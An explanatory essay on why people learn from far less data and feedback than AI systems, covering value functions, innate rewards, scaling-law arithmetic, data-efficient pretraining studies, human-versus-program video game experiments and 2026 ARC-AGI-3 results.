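A value function estimates, partway through a task, how well the task is likely to turn out. In Sutskever's example, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. Likewise, if a value function rates an approach to a mathematics problem as hopeless after a thousand steps, the model could learn to avoid that approach without waiting for the final score.

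The usual way to turn such estimates into feedback is to measure how they change. Suppose the assistant thinks a draft has a 50% chance of approval. She moves the surprising remark to the front, and her estimate rises to 70%. Then she adds music, and the estimate falls to 40%. The new opening gets a credit of 0.2 and the music a penalty of 0.3, before the editor has seen anything. This helps with credit assignment, because a single verdict on the finished clip wouldn't have separated the effects of the two changes.

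The estimates have to be accurate. Patel mentioned that DeepSeek's researchers had found it hard to predict the outcome of a half-finished attempt, partly because a model may pursue a wrong idea and then recover. Sutskever thought this showed too little faith in deep learning and expected value functions to become useful.

A value function lets the assistant apply what she already knows about the editor's taste at more points in the work, but it adds no new information about that taste. If she has no idea that the editor hates music, her estimate of the work's value won't fall when she adds some. The knowledge in a value function has to come from earlier feedback, other experience or evolution. For example, a learner driver has spent years as a passenger and already knows what it feels like to be too close to a wall.

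However, earlier experience may not fully explain why people learn to drive so quickly. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, points out that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years with virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He argues that if one existed, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

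Sutskever didn't think value functions explained the whole difference either. He said that anything you can do with a value function "you can do without, just more ...", and that the more fundamental problem was how badly models generalize.

### Built-in reward functions

Some of a person's sense of how things are going may be innate. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organization Convergent Research, proposed this on Patel's podcast at the end of 2025. AI researchers usually train a model on one or two simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone suggested that evolution gave the brain many more, which apply to different brain regions and at different ages. On this account, much of the efficiency of human learning comes from its reward functions, the rules that determine what counts as good or bad for the learner.

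People can't have evolved an innate reward for good video editing. Marblestone drew on Byrnes's theory of how crude innate reactions become attached to sophisticated ideas. Older parts of the brain, including the brainstem and hypothalamus, react to simple things such as a small creature scuttling nearby. The cortex learns to predict these reactions, and eventually the word "spider" alone causes alarm. By the same process, an assistant who was born disliking disapproval could come to feel uneasy about a dull opening before the editor sees it.

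Sutskever told Patel about a man with brain damage who no longer felt emotions. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that evolution had built emotions into the human value function in some important way. The story suggests that people need emotions to make decisions, but it doesn't show whether emotions make people learn faster.

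Sutskever also gave a reason to doubt that innate drives explain much of the gap between people and models. People have been evolving to see and move for millions of years, so inherited abilities could explain why we learn those skills quickly. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. If people also learn these reliably from little experience, he argued, then they "might have just better machine learning, period".

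Marblestone's supporters can reasonably reply that a drive doesn't have to be about mathematics to help with it. Curiosity, boredom and the wish to impress a teacher would be useful in almost any subject. Sutskever said that emotions work in so many situations because they are simple. But these drives mostly affect what a student pays attention to and when she gives up on an approach. They don't obviously explain how she can see two worked examples and then solve a problem that looks different from both. Explaining that part of the gap still seems to require either a strong prior or a better learning algorithm.

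### Where the inner critic belongs

An internal critic, such as a value function, is hard to assign to either view because it gives feedback to the part of the brain that learns, but to an outside observer it is part of how the person learns. Suppose the assistant improves quickly while the editor comments on five drafts a day and she makes 200 judgments of her own about them. If we count only the editor's comments, she learns from five signals a day and seems to have an excellent learning algorithm. If we count her own judgments too, she learns from 205 signals, and her algorithm may be quite ordinary.

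Some of the disagreement between the two views is about whether to classify a problem as one of feedback or of the learning algorithm. Greenblatt counted models' poor judgment of their own work as a lack of feedback, while Patel doubted that a better feedback product could give models his editors' ability to notice their own mistakes. The two could agree on all the facts here and still classify the problem differently. The learning programs in the Fido experiments are also hard to classify, because treating a biscuit as evidence is both a way of interpreting feedback and a different learning algorithm.

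Whichever label we use, whether the model lacks only a good critic is a factual question. Suppose developers gave a model a critic as good as the assistant's and trained the model on the critic's judgments with today's methods. If the model then learned the editor's taste from a few comments, it would have lacked only the critic, which developers could add without changing the rest of the training. If it still needed thousands of comments, they would have to change how it learns from each signal.

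## How much more data AI systems need, and what explains the difference

Patel's main evidence for the algorithm view is how much data models consume. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Poor feedback can't easily explain this difference, because pretraining gives the model a signal at every token. The more serious rival explanations are that people start with a better prior, that their senses supply far more data than the word count includes, and that their brains are bigger.

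### Checking the count

Patel's figure of 200 million words by the age of 18 is probably too high for most people. At the rate he assumes, 2,000 words an hour, a person would have to spend about 15 hours every day listening or reading. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) cites 50 to 100 million tokens as roughly the amount of language people may learn from.

By Patel's figure for how much language a person receives, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much. Patel rounds up to "close to a million" in his essay, a ratio that would require 200 trillion tokens. His argument would still hold even if the ratio were ten times too high.

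A bigger problem is that the person and the model learn different things. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, and some of its extra training text went toward that breadth. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but somehow knows it "much more deeply", and wouldn't make some of the mistakes models make. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what one ordinary adult knows.

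Patel also offers indirect evidence that data, rather than better learning methods, has driven recent progress. The research group Epoch AI found that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but can't copy its training tricks that way, so the tricks must matter less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because competitors can also learn the tricks when researchers publish their methods or change jobs, or can rediscover them independently.

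### Driving a car and operating a robot

Patel's other comparisons involve physical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting everything the teenager learned about the physical world in the previous 16 years, he writes, that is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

Patel's range fits Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's real-world driving. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, which at an average of 25 miles an hour is about 8 million hours, or about 90 times the teenager's total. Cars running Tesla's supervised driving software have covered about 10 billion miles, which at the same speed is over 4,000 times the teenager's total. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which these figures leave out. Miles driven are a crude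 measure of how much data a system needs, because a company doesn't train on every mile and may not have needed them all.

Patel points out that a person can learn within hours to control an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid remotely. Yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't enabled AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with these machines. An advantage of this comparison is that the person and the AI system use the same hardware, so clumsy motors or grippers can't explain the difference. However, the person brings decades of experience with their own hands, and perhaps some help from evolution.

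### Evolution as pretraining

Many people object that evolution was our pretraining, so it is unfair to compare the data a person sees in a lifetime with the data used to train a model from random weights. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes.

The genome is smaller than that. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so at two bits per letter it holds 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights, Patel's rough guess for a leading one, takes 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, nearly 7,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have encoded anything close to a finished set of brain connections in the genome.

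But a small prior can still save a lot of data. A newborn that expects solid objects, and expects faces to matter, has far fewer possibilities to consider than one that expects nothing. People rely on such expectations, and they get much slower at video games when experimenters remove the familiar cues. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have given us "a small amount of the most useful information possible", which is compatible with Patel's limit on size.

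Patel thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and objectives of the training procedure, while the brain's connections still have to form during life. If so, evolution produced the better learning algorithm or, on Marblestone's account, the better reward functions. People would still need less data than models, and developers would still have to find a substitute for what evolution produced.

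Sutskever's example of driving shows how hard it is to tell whether people learn quickly because of what evolution gave them or because they have a better learning algorithm. He remembers being excited about cars at five, and thinks he could already recognise them well enough to drive. Because a five-year-old spends most of the time at home and sees little variety, he accepts that evolution may explain much of our skill at seeing. He therefore bases his argument for a better human algorithm on mathematics and programming, which are newer skills.

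His argument has a gap, though, because people invented mathematics and programming languages and kept the notations that others could learn. A programming language has named objects, instructions in sequence and nested parts, much like everyday language and planning. A new subject can therefore still suit an old prior, so how fast students learn such subjects is weaker evidence for a better general algorithm than it first seems.

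### How much the senses add

A child also sees, hears and touches things, which a count of words leaves out. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, or 3,600 trillion bits over 100,000 waking hours. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits of new information per token, 100 trillion tokens of text contain 300 trillion bits. By this count, a person receives more data than an AI system, since one eye alone delivers 12 times as much as the largest text collections contain.

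Patel's own estimate is much lower. He thinks all the sensory information a person receives up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the figure is 10 to 100 billion, a model's training text is still 100 to 10,000 times larger. The two estimates differ so much because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. Someone who looks at a wall for an hour receives 36 billion bits and learns almost nothing, and there is no agreed way to subtract the repetition. A fair count would also have to include the images and video that many models now train on.

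Patel has a better reply that doesn't depend on counting data. People born blind miss nearly all of this visual data, yet they are as intelligent as everyone else except at tasks that require sight. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to earn a university degree and write a dozen books. If people learned quickly because of the billions of bits from their eyes, blindness should have a much bigger effect.

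He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but this is less convincing because a child in a signing family gets plenty of language through signs. The abilities of blind and deafblind people are strong evidence that the sheer volume of sensory data doesn't explain the difference. But these people still have touch, and they can act on the world and find out what happens, so their abilities don't settle whether a modest amount of experience is worth more when the learner can choose what to do next.

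### What a bigger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any current model. Patel assumes that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that a leading model has roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, perhaps models will learn from as little data as people do once they are 20 times larger.

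We can estimate how much this would help from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known is from a 2022 DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used their results to design a model called Chinchilla:

**loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β**

Loss is the average pretraining penalty per token. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The exponents α and β determine how fast those penalties shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

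The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. With a fixed computing budget, a developer who wants 1% more weights must therefore manage with about 1% less data. The extra weights reduce the size penalty by about α%, and the missing data increases the data penalty by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

**α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β**

The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.

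Now suppose the model has unlimited weights. The size penalty disappears, so the data penalty can grow to fill its place without making the model any worse. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss as before, then:

***B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β**

***D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)**

The answer depends only on the two exponents, which researchers have since revised. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives a further refit.

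| Source of the exponents | α | β | Most that unlimited size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla paper | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 6.2 times |

Patel's figure of about 10 therefore slightly favors his opponents. A model the size of a brain would save less data than the limit. With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, 20 times as many weights would cut the data needed by a factor of about four. Sutskever raised the possibility that neurons do more computing than we think. A synapse might then be equivalent to many weights, but the saving still couldn't exceed the limit.

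The derivation assumes that developers divide their computing optimally between model size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on more text instead, because it is cheaper to run and the extra text partly makes up for its size. Some use 2,000 tokens per weight instead of the optimal 20 or so. For such a model the size penalty is much larger than the data penalty, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 180. This may matter for driving, where the network has to fit on a computer in the car, but even a factor of 180 leaves most of a 50,000-fold difference unexplained.

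### Whether the law reaches that far

A formula fitted to one family of models may fail outside the tested range. The Chinchilla runs used models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and 5 to 500 billion tokens. Within that range, the main practical result is robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the best ratio of tokens to weights stays near 20 under three ways of counting the weights.

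The brain's ratio of data to size is far outside the range used to fit the formula. By Patel's figures, a person gets one word for every 500,000 synapses. The formula predicted losses that were much too low for large models trained on little data. Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five runs from their main fit for this reason, and these were the runs with the least data for their size, under 0.4 tokens per weight.

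Those runs may have failed because of how the researchers trained the models. A model with many weights and little training text can overfit, which means it memorizes its training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same 100 million tokens. After one pass through the text, the largest model had a loss of 5.30, worse than the smallest model's 4.87. They then trained the models on many passes with strong weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling the weights towards zero. This time the largest model had the lowest loss, at 3.34 compared with 3.62 for the smallest.

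Changing the training procedure thus reversed the effect of size. It also changed the form of the scaling law. In the Chinchilla formula, having less data raises a large model's loss by exactly as much as a small model's, because the formula adds separate penalties for limited size and limited data. Xu and colleagues found that having less data raises a large model's loss more. They proposed a formula in which the two penalties interact, and its typical error was less than a third of the Chinchilla formula's on their 20 combinations of model size and amount of data.

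So we can't rely on the figure of seven for a learner like the brain. But these results don't suggest that size alone would save thousands of times more data, and scarce data hurts large models more, which suggests the opposite. Patel concludes that people "are on a different scaling curve altogether". That seems right if it means that a brain-sized model trained with today's methods would still learn slowly, but different methods could give a different curve.

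### Getting more out of the same text

Developers have had little reason to look for such methods, because until recently they could nearly always get more text. That is changing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. They asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens, about as many words as in Patel's estimate for a person, if computing were unlimited.

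The models needed up to 30 times the usual weight decay. Training several models separately and combining their predictions also worked better than training one enormous model, perhaps because each model picks up different patterns from the same text. The combined method needs an estimated 5.17 times less data than the standard one. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept most of the benefit of combining them.

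In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with 100 million tokens. They saved copies of a model at intervals during training and trained each new copy partly to match the previous copy's probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text because they also show which other tokens would have been plausible. Combining the copies matched what a standard public training recipe would achieve with 12.9 times as much data. Simply combining eight separately trained models had already reached about 10 times.

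| Method | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|
| Also training on text with random words hidden (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times |
| Strong weight decay, larger models and combined predictions (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 5.2 times |
| Many linked copies of a model (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 times |

Another approach is to have a model write new training text from the existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) added up to 32 rephrasings of each document, which was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much data. The figure rose to 1.80 when they joined the rephrasings into long documents or inserted explanations into the originals.

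Purely artificial data has been less successful. Several groups had reported that models learn language faster if they first train on abstract patterns, such as nested brackets or grids of cells that change according to a hidden rule. This would be an easy way to build a useful prior. But Stern and colleagues found that training on these patterns never beat using the same amount of computing to train on ordinary text, even when text was so scarce that the model had to train on it repeatedly. When the patterns were added to ordinary training, they helped models that then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion. The models also forgot the patterns once they started training on real text.

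These multiples use different baselines and overlap, so multiplying them overstates their joint effect. Even so, their product (12.9 × 1.8 × 1.3) is only about 30, while Patel's lowest ratio is 50,000. The best system from Mandal and colleagues, trained on roughly half the number of words Patel allows for a human lifetime, answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions where guessing would give about 25%. That would be a poor score for an adult with ordinary schooling, but the model learned only from web pages, without senses or teachers.

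The results do support part of the algorithm view. With the same text and the same signal at each token, some training procedures got several times more out of the data than others. They needed more computing to do so, and the largest run by Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over the text in total. The extra computing might be worthwhile at work, where a company can buy more of it but an editor can comment on only so many drafts.

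### A first education and the next skill

Nearly all the figures so far concern initial training, which takes a model from random weights to general competence. A deployed model has already had that training, so on-the-job learning depends on how much data it needs for the next skill. If the huge initial training let a model learn every later skill from little data, the 50,000-fold ratio would hardly matter to an employer.

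Patel argues that AI systems also need a lot of data to learn later skills. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, companies that supply training data to AI developers, for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, draft realistic securities filings and write market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning. Once you are educated, he writes, "you don't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language".

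Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper reports one of the few measurements close to this case. They continued training a pretrained model on web pages about mathematics. Their improved method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The usual method evidently wasted data, but 4 billion tokens is still 20 times the number of words that Patel's person meets by adulthood, all of it on one subject that the model had partly learned already. The experiment didn't look for the smallest amount of data that would work, so a person's true advantage could be smaller than this suggests.

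An employer has far less material than that. If an editor comments on five drafts a day, at about 20 tokens per comment, a working year produces 25,000 tokens. Learning one editor's taste is a far smaller task than learning mathematics, but the data can't come from other companies, and the developer can't spread the cost over millions of users. Even if data efficiency in general training improved 17-fold or a hundredfold, a model might still have far too little feedback to learn the editor's taste.

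Patel's hundreds of experts are weaker evidence than they look, however, because they are preparing a model for every style, industry and odd request that millions of users might bring. An employee who formats documents for one office doesn't have to handle that range. Sutskever doubts that such training produces good judgment, for a similar reason. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and expects a talented student who practised for 100 hours to have the better career. On his account, developers keep adding practice tasks because what a model learns from one task carries over poorly to the next. If he is right, a model that has learned to cut one kind of interview will need new corrections for the next kind.

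The feedback may also explain some of the extra data AI systems need. Patel notes that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. But the student can read the worked solution and ask the teacher what went wrong, while the model usually gets only a score. The experts' examples partly make up for this. Because the learner and the feedback both differ in Patel's comparison, either could explain the extra attempts.

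## People and machines given the same task and the same feedback

A person and a program playing the same video game can see the same screen and receive the same score. If the person still learns faster, better feedback can't be the reason. The person must have known more at the start, chosen better things to try, or learned more from each result. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by hiding familiar cues from people and by building human assumptions into programs.

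### Learning Atari games in minutes

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared people with Double DQN (DDQN), a neural network that learns by trial and error to predict how many points each action will eventually bring. The researchers recruited 127 people online to each play one of four Atari games for at least 15 minutes. None had played their game before, and the researchers told them only which keys to use. People did better than a fully trained DDQN at two of the games and worse at the other two.

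In all four games, people beat random play within a minute, and within a few minutes they passed the scores DDQN reached after 115 hours. In three of the games, they needed 15 minutes to match DeepMind's human tester, who had practised each game for two hours.

The comparison favors people, as the researchers acknowledge, because DDQN starts with random weights and has to learn to interpret images. People also know what birds, fish and ice are. To test whether such knowledge mattered, the researchers blurred the animals in Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes. Players averaged 417 points in their first game with the blurred animals and 356 with the normal ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about real birds doesn't help much in Frostbite, where birds can push the player.

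Extra information about the game helped far more. Players who first read the original manual averaged 1,848 points in their first game, five times the usual score. Those who first watched 86 seconds of competent play averaged 1,144, a level that players without help took about five minutes to reach. People therefore learn faster with better information, as the feedback view predicts. But people who had neither the manual nor the video still learned roughly a thousand times faster than DDQN, even though they were given no more information than it was.

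### Hiding what players already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then made versions with the same layout and the same shortest route but different visual cues or controls, and had a new group of 120 people play each version.

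| What the researchers changed | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures disguised platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two of them alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
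| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 minutes | 40 |

Very general expectations mattered most. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell where the objects were than when they couldn't tell what the objects were. Still, showing the objects as plain blocks hid the order in which to reach them. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were blocks. With all the cues hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and because of this dropout the true average may be longer than 20 minutes.

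To compare people with a program, Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game that gave no reward until the player finished it. Forty people finished in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty, who saw unfamiliar textures, needed about 6,500. A reinforcement learning program designed to seek out surprising situations needed about 4 million actions with either appearance. That was about 1,300 times as many as the first group, but only about 600 times as many as the group that saw unfamiliar textures.

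In an online discussion of sample efficiency that Byrnes joined, one participant argued that people are less impressive once a game disables their prior knowledge, and that this suggests the human learning algorithm resembles known ones. The experiment supports the first claim, since hiding the visual cues made people 11 times slower. That removed about a factor of ten from their roughly thousandfold advantage over the program. But they could still finish the full game, which was too large for the reinforcement learning programs of the time to solve.

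People also kept much of their prior knowledge in the hardest version, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that a game has a goal. The researchers built another version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They didn't measure how other people did on it. The experiment shows that prior knowledge makes at least a tenfold difference in this kind of game, and possibly a much larger one.

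Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In one experiment, 30 people played a game that showed a robot and a princess. They went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they could find the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building human assumptions into a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program some of the assumptions that people bring to a game and tested whether it learned as fast as people do. They compared the program, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), with 300 people on 90 simple games, each played by 20 people.

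Every object was a block of one colour, and the colours changed from player to player, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. People still typically learned a game in several hundred actions, so their speed must have come from something more general than knowing what keys look like.

EMPA assumes that a game contains classes of objects, that objects in the same class behave alike, and that objects affect one another only when they touch. It also assumes that a player wins or loses when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. Each possible set of rules is a short program. In one, for example, touching a blue block destroys it, and the player wins when no blue blocks are left. EMPA weighs each set of rules by how well it explains its observations, with the same kind of calculation the assistant used to interpret the editor's remark.

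EMPA starts by treating all sets of rules as equally likely. A game with ten classes of objects has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets, but identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information. A single collision can rule out a large share of the possibilities, because EMPA assumes that the same collision always has the same effect.

EMPA also uses these assumptions to choose what to try. If it has never observed a red block touching a green one, it plans a route that will bring them together, even if that takes many steps. It plans by simulating the future under the most probable rules, giving credit for reaching subgoals and getting closer to them.

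The researchers measured learning efficiency as the share of levels a player completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat them on about two-thirds. DDQN was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 actions, while DDQN took 250,000 actions to solve two and did not solve the other three within a million.

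EMPA needed good exploration and planning as well as the right assumptions about objects. It failed at many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with partly random moves, and also when they weakened its planning. These versions could still infer rules from what they saw, but they seldom reached the situations that would have revealed the rules. Similarly, a new assistant who understands every comment an editor makes will get no feedback on unusual cases if they never show the editor any.

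EMPA had some advantages that people lacked. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it looked for rules in a simplified form of the language in which the games were written. The researchers leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits the program's assumptions less well.

Participants in the discussion that Byrnes joined disagreed about the result. One considered it irrelevant to deep learning because EMPA isn't a neural network. Another replied that if a known learning procedure can match people once it has good priors, then much of the human advantage must lie in the priors. The reply is reasonable, but EMPA also differs from DDQN in its learning procedure. EMPA considers explicit rules and can reject one after a single observation, while DDQN adjusts its weights slightly after each batch of experience. The study didn't test DDQN with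 the same priors, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the priors alone.

### Two hours of play and a lot of rehearsal

EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, uses neural networks and has no built-in knowledge of objects. It learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. According to the essay that started the discussion Byrnes joined, the program samples several actions before each move, simulates what would follow each one, drops the less promising ones and uses its remaining simulations on the rest. It also goes back over old experience with its latest predictions, so it can learn more than once from the same few seconds of play.

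Researchers tested it on Atari games with a limit of 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play per game. They put the scores of different games on a common scale:

**normalized score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)**

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches the human reference. EfficientZero V2 had a median of 1.29, so it beat the human reference in at least half of the games. Its mean was higher, at 2.43, because very high scores in some games raised the average.

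The program still does badly in games where the player must explore for a long time and make many correct moves before any reward comes. The essay attributes this to its lack of the prior knowledge that lets people guess that a key opens a door. Rehearsal can't fill this gap, because a program that has never come across the reward has no basis for simulating it. Two hours also seems slow by human standards, because players in a 2017 study by Tsividis and colleagues matched a practised tester in 15 minutes in three of the four games.

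A series of programs called Dreamer takes rehearsal further. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4 learned to do it without playing the real game. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside the simulation. It did substantially better than earlier programs that had learned from 100 times as much data. When given the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

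Byrnes objects to calling this human-like efficiency. He says that if he learned that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, had played only 100 of its 40 million training games on a real board and simulated the rest, he would find that interesting but would "still care about the 40,000,000 number". People rehearse games mentally too, but they take in little else while they do it, so he thinks rehearsal replaces some of their experience instead of adding to it. Another participant asked whether the brain might unconsciously run many fast simulations, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

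Patel agrees that the answer depends on what we count. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job, he says that the original EfficientZero plays dozens of simulated games for each step in the real game. At 50 per step, 100,000 real steps would involve 5 million simulated games. If we count those games, the program is no more efficient than its predecessors.

For an employer, though, only real experience is scarce. Patel points out that nobody can run an election or a court case a thousand times to see which decision made the difference, and the outcome may take months. Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when computing is plentiful and data is limited, but he objects to treating them as evidence that current algorithms learn the way people do.

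Rehearsal needs a good simulation, and for that reason Patel calls its use outside games much more speculative. An Atari game reacts the same way every time, and 100,000 actions are enough to learn most of its reactions. An assistant could also rehearse against an imaginary editor but, as with a value function, it would learn nothing about the real editor's taste beyond what her comments had already shown.

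### Counting a model's actions against a first-time player's

DDQN and EfficientZero start with no prior knowledge. Language models are a fairer match for people because they bring a great deal of knowledge to a new game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games built to compare people with language models. Each game is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players can press a few keys or click on a cell, but they get no instructions and have to work out even the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so that players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour.

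Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and used roughly the middle one as its baseline. A model's score for a level is:

**(baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²**

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is capped at 1.15, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many failures. Later levels count for more. The score doesn't count thinking, so a model can imagine as many moves as it likes before making one, and Byrnes's objection to EfficientZero applies here too.

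The foundation says people can solve all the games, but it kept only those that at least two of the ten testers finished. The baseline for a level also leaves out anyone who failed it. A score of 100% therefore means matching the people who succeeded, which is better than the average person would do.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
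| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes between moves | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning between moves | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The best models have caught up with first-time human players in about eight months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure covers the levels the model completed in one run at its highest reasoning effort, and the model averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level.

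### What held the models back

In the spring, models were poor at turning what they saw into rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures, when both models scored below 1%. The models noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule from it. They mistook the game for one they knew from training, much as Dubey's players assumed the princess was the goal. They also sometimes completed a level without learning why they had succeeded, and then couldn't use that success in the next one.

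A change in method could fix much of this without changing the weights. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, this method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13% to 95%, though the researchers used a higher reasoning effort to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score.

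The method closely resembles EMPA's, but a language model can write almost any rule as a program, so the researchers didn't have to supply a list of possible rules in advance. By September, GPT-6 Astra was working similarly without such a setup. ARC Prize observed that it described the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

Memory was another limit. The official *harness*, the software around a model that controls what it sees and what it keeps between moves, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company let the model keep that reasoning and summarize older material, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

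The same change made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra. At medium reasoning effort, it scored 38.6% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 98.4% when it could keep its reasoning. At the highest effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. More reasoning effort helped substantially only when the model had to work from its notes.

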